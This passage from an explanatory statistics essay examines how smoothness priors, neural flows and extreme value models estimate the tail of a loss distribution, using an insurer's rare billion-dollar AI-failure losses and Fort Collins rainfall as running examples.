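The error falls only with the fourth root of N P(x) ℓ, so a small error requires a large product. An error of 25% requires N P(x) ℓ to be 16, and an error of 10% requires 625. When the product is 1, the error is 50%, which is too large for a formula that assumes small errors. For the insurer's bell curve, the product is about 20 at the centre and 2.7 at the largest loss. At $1 billion, it is 0.02 if the bell curve is right, and the formula gives an error of 131%, which isn't a meaningful estimate.

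More data moves this limit outward, but slowly. For a power-law tail and a fixed ℓ, the value of x where N P(x) ℓ equals 1 grows as N^(1/(a+1)), while the largest observation typically grows as N^(1/a), so the gap between them widens. With a = 1, a hundred times as much data extends the reliable range by a factor of 10 and the largest observation by a factor of 100.

### Higher penalty orders give different tails

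Above the largest observation, the equation for penalty order m makes the 2m-th derivative of φ proportional to N Q(x). Where Q is negligible, that derivative is close to zero, and the conditions at the end of the range reduce φ to roughly a polynomial of degree m − 1. The tail is therefore roughly exponential for m = 2 and roughly a bell curve's for m = 3, and these forms are exact in Kinney's limit of infinite ℓ. For m = 1 the polynomial would be a constant, but a constant density on an unlimited range has infinite area. Q therefore never becomes negligible in the equation, which produces the inverse-square tail instead.

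The table combines this with the choice of scale. Its last column uses the insurer's logarithmic scale and assumes a density of 0.054 at the largest loss in every row. For m = 1, the column uses ℓ = 1. For m = 2, ln Q continues from the largest loss as a straight line with the bell curve's slope at that point. For m = 3, the estimate is the bell curve itself.

| Penalty order | Tail if x is the loss | Tail if x is the logarithm of the loss | Probability of a loss above $1 billion |
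|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power law with index 1 | Slower than any power law | 1.6% |
| 2 | Exponential | Power law | 0.09% |
| 3 | Bell curve | Lognormal | 0.01% |

At ten incidents a year, these probabilities mean average waits of about 6, 110 and 930 years. All three estimates are smooth and agree about the density at the largest loss. Chen and colleagues report that, in their experience, m = 3 nearly always works well, and it is a sensible default for the bulk of the distribution. An insurer that used m = 3 on a logarithmic scale would also be assuming a lognormal tail, probably without intending to.

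Instead of penalising the logarithm of the density, *Continuous Probability Distributions from Finite Data* (Schmidt, 1998) analyses a prior on its square root, which Good and Gaskins had used earlier. If the prior penalises the slope of the square root, the most probable square root is a sum of terms exp(−k|x − xᵢ|), one for each observation. The density beyond the data therefore falls exponentially, whereas a penalty of the same order on ln Q gave a power law.

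Schmidt also tried a prior that forbids variation above a chosen frequency. On samples of 20 and 1,000 points from a mixture of two bell curves, it gave visibly smoother estimates than the slope penalty, and it showed both peaks from only 20 points. The square root of the estimated density is a sum of waves that shrink as 1/x, so far from the data the density oscillates under an envelope that falls as 1/x². This tail is heavier than the slope penalty's, even though the estimate looked smoother where most of the data lie. Schmidt recommends choosing the prior separately for each problem.

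### Priors that do not depend on the scale

Taking logarithms changes the answer, a problem Periwal (1997) tried to remove in *Reparametrization invariant statistical inference and gravity*. Periwal requires that the estimated probability of a given range of losses stay the same when x is replaced with any increasing function of x. The 1996 prior fails this test because ℓ is the same everywhere. The paper replaces ℓ with an unknown local scale that varies with x, and describes that scale with the mathematics physicists use for a field in curved space.

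In the most probable solution, the density is uniform in a new coordinate y that runs from 0 to 1. The value of y at any loss is the fraction of observations up to that loss. An analyst who takes logarithms of the losses first gets the same y for every incident, so the answer no longer depends on the scale.

But y reaches 1 at the largest observation, which leaves no probability beyond it, so the insurer's estimate for losses above $20 million would be exactly zero. As a density in x, the solution is the row of spikes that a smoothness prior is supposed to prevent. Periwal's sequel, *Geometric statistical inference*, notes that the solution is valid only for an infinite sample and derives corrections for finite ones. With these corrections, the random error is 1/(2N^(1/4)) at every x, or 19% for 50 losses. Periwal concludes that the estimate will make sense even where P is small.

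This conclusion is too strong for the insurer's purpose. The smoothing width in y is 1/√N, which for 50 losses is 14% of the total probability, or about seven losses. The last smoothing width therefore runs from roughly the seventh-largest loss to infinity, and an error that is uniform in y barely constrains how the probability is spread within that range. The calculation also sets the local scale equal to the true density, which the insurer doesn't know. Nemenman and Bialek thought that combining Periwal's prior with their method for learning ℓ would give a theory without arbitrary parameters, but they left this for future work.

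### A distant second hump costs almost nothing

The estimate so far is the single most probable density, but the prior also allows others, including some with a second hump far beyond the data. A separate class of catastrophic failure would appear as such a hump, with few losses in size between the familiar incidents and the disasters.

To see how strongly the prior discourages this, measure losses in units of $10 million, with ℓ = 1. Let φ fall by 5 between $1 billion and $2 billion and rise by 5 between $2 billion and $3 billion. The density at the peak is then 148 times the density on either side. The slope of φ is 5/100, or 0.05, over a total of 200 units, so the addition to the penalty is

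½ × 0.05² × 200 = 0.25

This multiplies the prior weight by 0.78. A hump of the same height that rose and fell over one unit each way would add 25 to the penalty and divide the weight by about 70 billion. The prior therefore penalizes narrow humps heavily and wide ones almost not at all. A higher penalty order m reduces the penalty on wide humps further, because stretching a hump tenfold divides its penalty by 10 for m = 1, by 1,000 for m = 2 and by 100,000 for m = 3.

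The data are also only weak evidence against the hump. If the hump holds a share q of the total probability, only 1 − q is left for the region containing the 50 observed losses, so the likelihood is multiplied by (1 − q)⁵⁰, which is 0.61 for q = 1%. With the penalty included, a density with this hump keeps about half the posterior weight of the same density without it. The likelihood falls to 5% of its value without the hump only when q reaches 5.8%, which is the upper bound the insurer already had from counting alone.

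On the base-10 logarithmic scale, $1 billion and $3 billion are less than half a unit apart, and the same hump adds more than 100 to the penalty. The analyst's choice of scale alone can therefore determine whether a smoothness prior practically rules out a cluster of billion-dollar failures (with losses in logarithms) or permits one (with losses in dollars).

### Spurious probability far from the data

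An analyst can express this kind of uncertainty by drawing many densities from the posterior instead of reporting only the most probable one. Chen and colleagues found the spurious probability this way in their sample of 30 points, which came from a mixture of two bell curves on an interval from −15 to 15, with m = 3. The most probable density looked fine, but many of the 100 densities they drew around it had "wisps", their term for large amounts of probability near the ends of the interval.

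The cause was the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a multidimensional bell curve around the most probable φ. Earlier work on this method had recommended it. If φ changes by δ at a point where the estimated density is Q, the part of the penalty that comes from the data is proportional to

N L Q × (e^(−δ) − 1 + δ)

where L is the length of the interval. For small δ, the bracket is close to δ²/2, which is the same for rises and falls. Where data are plentiful, N L Q is large, only small changes are plausible, and the approximation works. Where data are scarce, large changes are plausible and the symmetry disappears. Lowering φ raises the density, and its true cost grows exponentially, while the approximation charges only for the square.

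Suppose N L Q is 0.01 at some point and a typical change has a penalty of 1. Under the exact expression, the density there can rise about 100-fold, whereas under the approximation δ can reach −14, a rise of more than a millionfold. A 100-fold rise brings the density to 1/(NL), the border between the data-rich and data-poor regions, and this upper limit is the same however low the estimate started. If the data-poor region covers most of the interval, a density at this limit gives the region a total probability of about 1/N. That is the same order of magnitude as the 3/n bound, so the exact posterior allows about as much probability in the data-poor region as a count of the observations does.

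To remove the wisps, Chen and colleagues drew densities from the approximate posterior, weighted each by the ratio of its exact posterior probability to its approximate one, and resampled from that set in proportion to the weights. None of the 100 resampled densities had wisps. They also tried correcting the approximation with a series of small adjustments, a technique from particle physics, but estimated that the series would need more than 100 orders near the ends of the interval. With 100 data points from the same mixture, wisps appeared on the interval from −15 to 15 but not on the interval from −3 to 3, which had data throughout.

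They give two reasons why wisps were worst at the ends. The estimated density is lowest there, and the smoothness penalty, which is the only thing holding the density down, works less well where there is data on only one side. Both reasons apply to the insurer's tail.

### Tests on samples of 10 and 100

Chen and colleagues tested the corrected method on 100 samples of 10 points and 100 samples of 100 points from each of several known densities. They compared the smoothness prior, with order m from 1 to 4, against a kernel method and a Bayesian mixture of bell curves. The smoothness prior was usually about as accurate as the others with 10 points and somewhat more accurate with 100, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Order 1 was less accurate than the higher orders because it puts a cusp at every observation.

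They also checked whether the method's uncertainty estimates were accurate. For each sample of 10 data points, they ranked the true density's distance from the estimate among the distances of densities drawn from the posterior. If the posterior describes the uncertainty correctly, these ranks are spread evenly. They were remarkably even for m = 2, 3 and 4, which is impressive with so little data. The method overestimated the uncertainty for m = 1, and the two competing methods underestimated it.

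One of the known densities was a Pareto distribution, a power law with a tail index of 3, but it was restricted to the interval from 1 to 4, so it did not test the tail beyond 4. Without that restriction, 1.6% of the probability would lie above 4, 0.1% above 10 and one part in a million above 100. The test removed this probability from both the target and the estimate. With 100 points, a region is data-poor where the density is below 0.003. The density never falls below about 0.012 within the interval, so those samples had no data-poor region. With 10 points, the threshold is 0.033, and the region above about 3.1 is data-poor. Even there, the Kullback–Leibler divergence weights each error by the true density, so it is not very sensitive to mistakes where little probability lies.

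In the paper's example with real data, the method found a small hump that had observations in it. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider had recorded 58 collision events, of which about 10% came from the Higgs boson and the rest from background processes. The estimate had a clear peak near the Higgs mass of 125 GeV. Of the densities drawn from the posterior, 81% had exactly one peak between 110 and 140 GeV, and the peaks averaged 127.1 GeV. About six Higgs events were enough because they lay in the middle of the data, with background events on both sides, whereas the insurer has no observed losses in the region that worries it.

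### Neural density models

Many analysts now estimate densities with neural networks, which need no explicit smoothness prior. A normalizing flow, for example, draws a number z from a bell curve and passes it through a learned function T, so that x = T(z) has approximately the distribution of the data. But the form of T also restricts the tail. Most such networks are Lipschitz, meaning the slope of T never exceeds some fixed number M. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) notes that this holds for any network built from linear layers with standard activation functions between them (simple nonlinear steps such as ReLU, tanh and sigmoid).

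A limit on the slope of T keeps the tail light. If T(0) = 0 and the slope limit M is 10, then T(z) can exceed 1,000 only if z exceeds 100. If z follows a standard bell curve, the probability is less than 10^(−2000). *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) proves that any Lipschitz function of a light-tailed variable is light-tailed.

They also trained flows on 10,000 samples from a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution. They measured each tail by the power at which its extreme quantiles grow, so a larger value means a heavier tail. The value was 0.81 for the target and 0.15 for the bell curve from which the flow started. After training, the flow's value was still 0.15. Yet the average log-likelihood of held-out data under the flow differed from its value under the true density by only 0.13, so an analyst who judged the model by its fit would have had little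 warning that its tail was too light.

*On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (Tam and Dunson, 2025) extends the result to other common generators, including diffusion models, and shows that the probability that any one component of the output is further than t from its mean is at most 2 exp(−t²/C²). More training data or a larger network doesn't remove this limit. However, C grows with M, so a steep enough function could imitate a heavy tail over a limited range. The paper's experiments suggest that training doesn't find such functions. A network trained on 10,000 draws from a very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution reproduced its centre but generated no outliers. Another, trained on 4,096 daily returns of two American stock indices, captured the correlation between them but understated the extremes.

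Removing the limit on the slope can make the model unstable, as Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*. For any function of a standard bell curve, the variance of the output is at most the average squared slope, so a target with a very large variance needs very steep slopes, which amplify small numerical errors. Jaini and colleagues had already seen this problem in practice. Several popular flows could produce heavier tails in their original form, but training became unstable, and the versions in general use limit the slope.

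Widely separated humps also require T to have steep slopes, because it must cross the gap quickly to put little probability there. For two equal bell curves centred at −a and a, each with standard deviation σ, the standard increasing map has a slope of σ exp(a²/(2σ²)) at the midpoint. With σ = 1 and a = 5, that is about 270,000. In one of Tam and colleagues' simulations, the flow missed one of two humps completely. The smoothness prior errs in the opposite direction because it barely penalizes a distant hump.

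One remedy is another change of scale. Tam and colleagues apply the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is close to a straight line near zero and to a logarithm far from zero. It turns any power-law tail into an exponential one, even if the tail index is unknown, and in their simulations it made the flow's tail much more accurate. But they propose it for cases where the target density is known up to a constant factor, and the insurer has only a list of losses. If the insurer used the transformation with a Lipschitz network, the model's tail in dollars would be no heavier than lognormal, which is still lighter than any power law.

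The other remedies put a heavy tail into the model directly. Jaini and colleagues started their flow from a Student-t distribution and let training adjust how heavy its tail was. The tail measure rose from 0.15 to 0.80, against a target of 0.81. *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) uses flows that leave x unchanged outside a central range, so the output has exactly the same tail as the starting distribution. Training can then improve the fit in the bulk without changing the shape of the tail.

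Theory offers some support for this approach. *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2026) proves that flows can learn heavy-tailed distributions under mild assumptions about the target and the class of functions. The flow is guaranteed to converge only to the best member of that class, so the result helps only if the class includes functions that produce suitable tails. For diffusion models, *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) finds that heavy-tailed noise gives a faster start, but training errors accumulate and can outweigh this benefit in finite samples.

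Hickling and Prangle (2024) show in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* that networks train poorly on heavy-tailed inputs. Their method therefore keeps the bell curve as its starting distribution and adds a final layer that stretches the tails into power laws. The layer has one parameter for each tail, which sets that tail's extreme value index ξ. Training can adjust these parameters along with the rest of the network, but the result is sensitive to their starting values. In an alternative version, they first estimate ξ from the largest observations with a standard tool of extreme value theory, then hold it fixed while the network learns the bulk of the distribution.

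## Adding a tail model: theorems and simulation tests

An analyst can describe the tail with a family of curves from extreme value theory and the rest of the distribution with a smoothness prior. Hickling and Prangle made the same division but used a neural network instead of the prior. Extreme value theory assumes only that the tail settles into a regular form.

### Thresholds and the generalised Pareto distribution

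Sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, almost whatever distribution the quantities come from. Large values have a similar limit. Take a high threshold u, keep only the observations above it and subtract u from each. For most data, the distribution of these excesses approaches one family of curves as u rises, a result from the 1970s that Cunningham (2020), in *A Data-Retaining Framework for Tail Estimation*, credits to Pickands and to Balkema and de Haan. The family is the generalised Pareto distribution, under which

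P(X > u + y) = P(X > u) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is a scale in the units of the data and ξ is the extreme value index. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with tail index a = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the last factor becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). Jones and colleagues use this case, named after Gumbel, to forecast rare language model outputs. If ξ is negative, no value can lie more than σ/|ξ| above the threshold.

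The theorem applies only if the excesses, suitably rescaled, have a limiting distribution. Some smooth densities don't meet this condition. For example, the slope penalty on a logarithmic scale gave the insurer a density whose tail falls more slowly than any power law.

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 observations lie above the threshold and that σ is 1. The table shows what three values of ξ predict.

| ξ | Expected observations more than 2 units above the threshold | More than 5 units above | Probability of a value more than 100 units above |
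|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 4.1 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 2 in 10⁴⁵ |

Fifty observations are hardly enough to distinguish the first two rows. If three of the observations lie more than 5 units above the threshold, either value of ξ is believable, but at 100 units the two predictions differ by a factor of about 1,600.

A low threshold biases the estimate of ξ because it includes observations from the bulk, which need not follow the limiting curve. A high threshold leaves few observations, so the estimate has a large random error. Cunningham notes that no method for choosing the threshold is generally accepted.

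Even a reasonable threshold leaves the insurer very little data. Suppose it uses its ten largest losses, which lie above about $1.4 million. A common estimator of ξ, published by Hill in 1975, averages the natural logarithms of the ratios of these losses to the eleventh largest. Its standard error is ξ/√10, or about a third of ξ, even if the tail above $1.4 million is exactly a power law. If the estimate is 1, the probability that the next incident will cost more than $1 billion is about 0.03%. Raising the estimate by one standard error changes this probability to 0.14%, and lowering it by one changes it to 0.001%. At ten incidents a year, the average wait for such a loss could therefore be anywhere from about 70 years to more than 7,000.

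### How soon the tail settles

The theorem describes a limit, but an analyst always works at some finite threshold, where the tail may still be far from its limiting form. Hall and Welsh (1984), in *Best Attainable Rates of Convergence for Estimates of Parameters of Regular Variation*, worked out how much accuracy this costs. They studied power-law tails of the form

P(X > x) = c x^(−a) × (1 + R(x)), with |R(x)| ≤ A x^(−ab)

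where b sets how quickly the departure R(x) from an exact power law dies away. Take c and A to be 1, and look at the level that one observation in 1,000 exceeds. There, R can be at most 0.1% if b is 1, but it can be 3% if b is 0.5 and 25% if b is 0.2.

The best possible accuracy comes from balancing random error against bias. If the analyst uses the k largest of n observations, the random error in the index is roughly 1/√k. The smallest of those k lies where the exceedance probability is about k/n, so the bias from R is roughly (k/n)ᵇ. The two are equal when k is n^(2b/(2b+1)), which gives an error of n^(−b/(2b+1)). Hall and Welsh proved that no estimator's error can shrink faster than this for every distribution in the class.

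| b | Error in the index falls as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times as much |
| 1 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 0.5 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| 0.2 | n^(−1/7) | 128 times |

For a generalised Pareto curve, b equals ξ, so lighter power-law tails of this kind approach a pure power law more slowly, and their index is harder to estimate.

*Lower bounds to the accuracy of inference on heavy tails* (Novak, 2014) gives a short proof that shows why the tail index is hard to estimate. It compares two distributions that are identical up to a high level and have different indices above it. For b = 1 and 1,000 observations, the indices can be 1 and 1.1, with the distributions separating at the level that 10% of observations exceed. Only the 100 or so observations above that level help identify the true distribution. By Novak's inequality, every estimator has, under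 at least one of the two distributions, at least a 19% chance of missing the index by 0.05 or more. At a thousand times the level where the distributions separate, their exceedance probabilities differ by a factor of two.

The exponent b/(2b+1) has the same form as α/(2α+1), the exponent for learning a density of smoothness α. In *Adaptive Estimates of Parameters of Regular Variation*, Hall and Welsh point out that the best way to construct the estimator depends on unknown features of the distribution, as it does when estimating a density at a single point. They show that adaptive methods can choose the construction from the data. These methods still need the tail to belong to some class of this kind, however, because the class of all power-law tails is, as Novak puts it, too "rich" for meaningful inference. Restricting the tail to such a class is therefore a smoothness assumption, with b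 measuring smoothness at infinity instead of in the bulk.

### Accurate densities with the wrong tail

A density estimate can be accurate overall and still have the wrong tail index. If 0.1% of any bell curve's probability is replaced with a power law of index 1, the area between the old and new densities is at most 0.2%, and a sample of 50 has a 95% chance of containing nothing from the power law. Far enough into the tail, though, nearly all the probability comes from the power law. The replaced share can be arbitrarily small, so two densities can have very different tail indices however small the area between them.

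*On Posterior Consistency of Tail Index for Bayesian Kernel Mixture Models* (Li, Lin and Dunson, 2015) shows that this is a practical problem for some of the most popular Bayesian methods. These methods build the density as a weighted sum of simple curves, called kernels, and put a prior on the kernels' weights, centres and widths. If the number of kernels is finite, every density the prior can produce has the same tail index as the kernel. This holds even when the widths vary, because widening a power-law kernel only raises its tail by a constant factor.

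Li and colleagues prove that even a mixture of infinitely many kernels generally does not produce a range of tail indices, although its widths could in principle grow fast enough to do so. Under the standard prior for such mixtures, the Dirichlet process, the index can vary only if the distributions that supply the centres and widths have tails that fall at about the rate 1/ln x. Hardly any commonly used distribution has tails this heavy. In the usual mixture of bell curves, both distributions have much lighter tails, so every density in the posterior has a light tail, even if the data come from a power law. Tokdar had earlier proved that this same mixture converges, in a weak sense, to the true density for some power laws with an index below 1. For those power laws, an analyst with unlimited data would recover the right density in that weak sense but still have the wrong tail index.

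Li and colleagues' remedy is to mix over the index, modelling the distribution as a weighted sum of pure power laws. The smallest index determines the tail, and they prove that its posterior converges to the true value. The proof requires the true distribution to be a sum of power laws with positive weights, which rules out an exceedance probability of 2/x − 1/x², for example. The prior must also give the heaviest-tailed component a minimum weight, which can shrink only slowly as data accumulate. In the paper's illustration, the minimum is (ln n)^(−1/3), or 52% of the total probability for 1,000 observations. That is too high for an insurer worried about a rare class of very heavy losses.

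### A smoothness prior on transformed data

Tokdar, Jiang and Cunningham (2022), in *Heavy-Tailed Density Estimation*, combine the two kinds of assumption in one model. They write the density of a positive quantity y as

f(y) = g(y) × ψ(G(y))

where g is a generalised Pareto density, G(y) is the probability it gives to values below y, and ψ is an unknown density on the interval from 0 to 1. Each observation y becomes u = G(y). If the generalised Pareto curve were exactly right, the transformed values would be uniform and ψ would be flat. Otherwise ψ corrects the curve, and its smoothness prior is Leonard's logistic Gaussian process.

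The transformation compresses the far tail into a small part of the interval, where a smooth ψ has little room to change. With ξ = 0.5 and σ = 1, it maps 2 to 0.75, 18 to 0.99 and 198 to 0.9999, so everything above 18 lies in the last hundredth of the interval. Under the prior that Tokdar and colleagues used, the values of ln ψ at points a tenth of the interval apart usually have a correlation between 0.28 and 0.84, which implies a correlation above 0.98 for points a hundredth apart. Far out, then, f is the generalised Pareto tail multiplied by the constant ψ(1). ψ can raise or lower the tail, but how fast the tail falls depends only on ξ.

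Unlike Periwal's coordinate, u reaches 1 only at infinity, so the model leaves some probability beyond the largest observation.

The model estimates ξ, σ and ψ together from all the data, with no threshold. The prior on ξ covers the range from 0 to 2 and peaks gently at 0.5. Different pairs of σ and ψ can produce the same density, which is useful because the prior gives more weight to pairs with a flatter ψ. In one example, 80% of the probability follows a generalised Pareto curve with ξ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and the other 20% is a hump around 4. ψ has a pronounced hump when σ = 1 but is much flatter when σ = 4. In a sample of 1,000, the posterior settled near σ = 4 with a tail index of 2.1, close to the true value of 2.

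Tokdar and colleagues prove two theorems about this model. Both assume independent observations from one distribution and a prior that confines the tail index and σ to fixed ranges. The first theorem is about the whole density. If the true density is bounded and continuous and has a power-law tail with an index inside the allowed range, the posterior converges to it, with distance measured by the area between density curves.

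The second theorem concerns the tail index and needs more. The true density must have the form g(y)ψ(G(y)) exactly, and ln ψ must have a smoothness β greater than 2, where β is roughly the number of derivatives it has. The smoothness and the tail must also satisfy

β × min(1, ξ) > 3/2

Under these conditions, the posterior for the tail index concentrates around the true value, and the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−ρ) for some positive ρ, up to logarithmic factors. The inequality requires a rough density to have a heavy tail. Tokdar and colleagues explain that the bulk of a rough density carries less information about its tail, so more observations have to come from the tail itself. A smoothness of 2 is enough when ξ = 1, but it must exceed 7.5 when ξ = 0.2.

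If ψ is infinitely smooth, ρ can be arbitrarily close to 1/3 for ξ = 1 and to 1/4 for ξ = 0.5, matching the best rates of Hall and Welsh. For ξ = 0.2, ρ approaches only 1/10. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data, compared with 128 times at the best rate for the class. Tokdar and colleagues do not know whether the dependence on smoothness is inherent in the problem or comes from their method of proof.

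The main condition requires ψ to stay smooth right up to u = 1. The insurer cannot check this because it has no observations near u = 1.

### Simulations with known tails

To test the model on samples of realistic size, Tokdar and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 observations for each of 15 settings, combining five values of ξ with three shapes. The first shape was a generalised Pareto distribution. The second was the distribution of the largest of four draws from a generalised Pareto, which has a different bulk but the same tail index. The third was the positive half of a Student-t distribution (the half-t). They compared the model with a standard threshold method, which fits a generalised Pareto curve above an automatically chosen threshold. The table gives the results for ξ = 0.2. Its last column shows the average error in estimating the level that one observation in 100,000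 exceeds, as a share of the true level.

| True shape | Method | Typical error in ξ | 95% intervals containing the true ξ | Error in the 1-in-100,000 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Pareto | Joint | 0.06 | 100% | 34% |
| | Threshold | 0.15 | 90% | 103% |
| Largest of four draws | Joint | 0.06 | 98% | 34% |
| | Threshold | 0.11 | 92% | 71% |
| Half-t | Joint | 0.11 | 56% | 27% |
| | Threshold | 0.11 | 94% | 71% |

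The joint model performed best by a wide margin on the first shape, as expected, because the data came from its own tail family. It kept most of that advantage on the second shape.

The half-t violates the condition of the second theorem. Its tail approaches a power law differently from a generalised Pareto curve, and for ξ below 1 the slope of ln ψ becomes infinite at u = 1. A smoothness prior cannot follow a change that abrupt, so the fitted model compensated with a lighter tail. Its estimates of ξ were too low by 0.10 on average, an error half the size of the true value, and its intervals were so narrow that 44% of them missed the true value.

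The estimated levels still stayed close to the truth, because the errors in ξ and ψ partly cancel within the range of the test. This held less well for the lightest tail (ξ = 0.1), where the intervals for the 1-in-1,000 level contained the true value in only 72% of datasets. Even there, the joint estimates were of the right size, whereas the threshold method's intervals often extended several orders of magnitude too high.

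The insurer needs a probability, and an error in the estimated level can correspond to a much larger error in the probability. If the tail index is 5, a level that is 27% too high corresponds to a probability that is too high by a factor of 1.27⁵, or about 3. A level that is 103% too high corresponds to a factor of 35. With ξ = 0.2, the test also extrapolates only a short distance, since an event 100 times rarer than one in 1,000 has a level only about 2.5 times higher. The insurer's $1 billion is 50 times its largest loss. The settings with ξ = 1 are closer to the insurer's problem because the level is 100 times higher. In those settings, the joint model's error in the level ranged from 82% for the half-t to 145% for the generalised Pareto shape.

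Cunningham had tested an earlier version of the model with ξ = 0.25 and found a case where threshold methods work better. Below a certain value the data followed a gamma distribution (a light-tailed curve with one hump), and the largest 8% followed a generalised Pareto tail that began abruptly. In samples of 5,000, the joint model's intervals contained the true ξ 76% of the time, and it overestimated the 1-in-10,000 level by nearly 20%. Threshold methods, which discard the bulk, had 40% to 80% smaller errors in the far tail. Discarding the lowest 70% of the data before fitting the joint model raised its coverage to 82% and made it the most accurate method at the highest levels. If severe AI failures have different causes from minor ones, the insurer's losses may have a similar break between bulk and tail. The joint model would then estimate severe losses partly from unrelated minor ones.

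Cunningham also tried a half-t as the starting point instead of the generalised Pareto curve. On data that mixed a half-t with half of a bell curve, this raised the coverage of ξ from 35% to 94%. But the generalised Pareto version, despite having the wrong tail family, was more accurate at the most extreme levels because its estimates varied less from sample to sample. Cunningham found no clear rule for choosing between them.

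### A century of rain in Fort Collins

Tokdar and colleagues applied their model to daily rainfall at one gauge in Fort Collins, Colorado, from 1900 to 1999. Threshold methods had given ambiguous results for this record. According to Scarrott and MacDonald, the usual diagnostic plots support thresholds of 0.4, 0.85 and 1.2 inches, which give ξ estimates of 0.21, 0.13 and 0.003. The tail could therefore be anything from a clear power law to nearly exponential.

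The joint model estimated ξ at 0.22, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.30. A threshold fit at 0.93 inches gave the same estimate with a wider interval, from 0.08 to 0.41. The wettest day of the century had 4.63 inches, and the joint model estimated that days at least that wet occur every 48 years on average, with an interval from 23 to 122 years. For days with at least 3 inches, the estimate was every 10 years, which agrees well with the ten such days in the record. For days with at least 5 inches, which the gauge never recorded, it was every 64 years, with an interval from 29 to 179.

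Tokdar and colleagues had to discard most of the record to get these results. Of its 36,524 daily measurements, 78% are zero. The rest are rounded to the nearest hundredth of an inch, so many are identical. A smooth density cannot reproduce these ties or the large spike at zero. The researchers broke the ties by adding a small random amount to each measurement, and removed everything below 0.03 inches, which left 6,180 days.

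The cutoff strongly affected the estimate of ξ. Including the days with 0.02 inches raised it to about 0.30, the same as using all non-zero days (interval 0.25 to 0.36). Raising the cutoff to 0.1 or 0.4 inches changed the estimate less, to 0.19 and 0.16 respectively. The surplus of tiny measurements had distorted the estimate of the tail because one smoothness assumption covers the whole density. In the earlier example with 5% of the data above the threshold, raising ξ from 0.22 to 0.30 makes a value 100 units above the threshold about 16 times as likely.

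An insurer's record could have the same defects if many incidents cost nothing and adjusters round the other losses. Tokdar and colleagues suggest choosing a point above which the density seems uniformly smooth and using only the data above it. This brings back a threshold, but a low one that keeps far more data than the usual kind.

### The data needed for one in a million

Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic. In their Winter Simulation Conference paper, *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, they asked how many independent observations an analyst needs to estimate an exceedance probability p to within 10%, with 95% confidence. The naive estimate, which is the share of observations above the level, needs roughly 480/p observations, enough for about 480 exceedances. If p is one in a million, that is about 480 million observations.

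Knowing the family of the distribution greatly reduces the number of observations needed. For an exact power law above a known starting point, the relative error in p is about ln(1/p) times the relative error in ξ. When p is one in a million, ln(1/p) is 13.8, so ξ must be accurate to about 0.7%. Every observation helps to estimate ξ, and by Ahn and colleagues' formula, about 150,000 are enough.

The advantage disappeared when they assumed only a generalised Pareto distribution and estimated ξ with an adaptive version of Hill's method. This method treats the largest observations as an exact power law, which a generalised Pareto tail approaches only gradually. The error in ξ therefore falls at the Hall and Welsh rate with b = ξ, and the number of observations grows as

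(ln(1/p) / δ)^((1+2ξ)/ξ)

where δ is the permitted relative error. For ξ = 0.5 the exponent is 4, and with p at one in a million and δ at 10% the expression is about 360 million, before multiplying by constants. For ξ = 0.2 the exponent is 7 and the result is about 10¹⁵. In simulations with ξ = 0.5, the naive estimate needed fewer observations for probabilities down to about one in a million. Ahn and colleagues call this sobering, because researchers commonly use extreme value methods for probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

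That comparison depends heavily on the estimator. If the data follow a generalised Pareto distribution, maximum likelihood can use its exact functional form, and the error in ξ falls as n^(−1/2). By the standard large-sample formula, maximum likelihood with ξ = 0.5 needs about 430,000 observations for the same accuracy at a probability of one in a million, roughly a thousandth of what the naive estimate needs. Ahn and colleagues also estimate σ from the sample mean. Their proof requires a finite variance, which a generalised Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.5 does not have, so the proof does not cover their simulation.

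Their results are consistent with those of Tokdar and colleagues, who fixed the sample at 1,000 and accepted much larger errors. At that size the naive estimate of a probability of 1 in 100,000 is useless, because it is zero in 99% of samples and at least 100 times too high in the rest. For a generalised Pareto tail with ξ = 0.2, the joint model's typical error is 34% in the level, which corresponds to a factor of about 4 in the probability. This fails the 10% standard, but the joint model's estimate is still far more informative than an estimate of zero.

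Which method looks better depends heavily on the permitted error. Raising it from 10% to 50% reduces the naive requirement by a factor of about 25, while the formula for the extreme value method with ξ = 0.5 gives a reduction by a factor of 625. An insurer would find it useful to know the probability of a billion-dollar loss to within a factor of three, and at that accuracy extrapolation can do much better than counting, provided the tail model is right.

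Ahn and colleagues point out that a low confidence requirement is harder to justify for catastrophes. Suppose the method fails 5% of the time and a cautious analyst treats the event as certain in those cases. The overall estimate is then at least 5%, however small p is. The failure rate has to be about as small as p before p matters. The number of observations needed grows only logarithmically as the failure rate falls. For the naive estimate at one in a million, about four times as many are needed.

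Choosing the wrong family of curves is a greater danger. For one dataset with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, Ahn and colleagues put the probability of exceeding 16.3 at 4 in a million with a bell curve and about 1,000 times higher with a generalised Pareto fit. They also tested the generalised Pareto fit on a density proportional to (ln(1+x)/(1+x))³, whose tail index is 2 in the limit. Because of the logarithm, the density does not become proportional to any power of x, even in the limit, so it belongs to none of Hall and Welsh's classes. Even with more than a billion observations and a wide range of thresholds, the fit did not estimate a probability of about one in a million to within 10%.

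The reason is that this tail keeps getting steeper. At the level that 1% of observations exceed, it falls like a power law with an index of about 1.47. At the one-in-a-million level the index is 1.73, still well below 2. Extrapolating from the 1% level with the index there would overestimate the one-in-a-million probability by a factor of 2.5. Doing the same from the 0.1% level would overestimate it by about 45%. Either estimate would be good enough for an insurer, but only because this tail's steepness changes slowly and in one direction.

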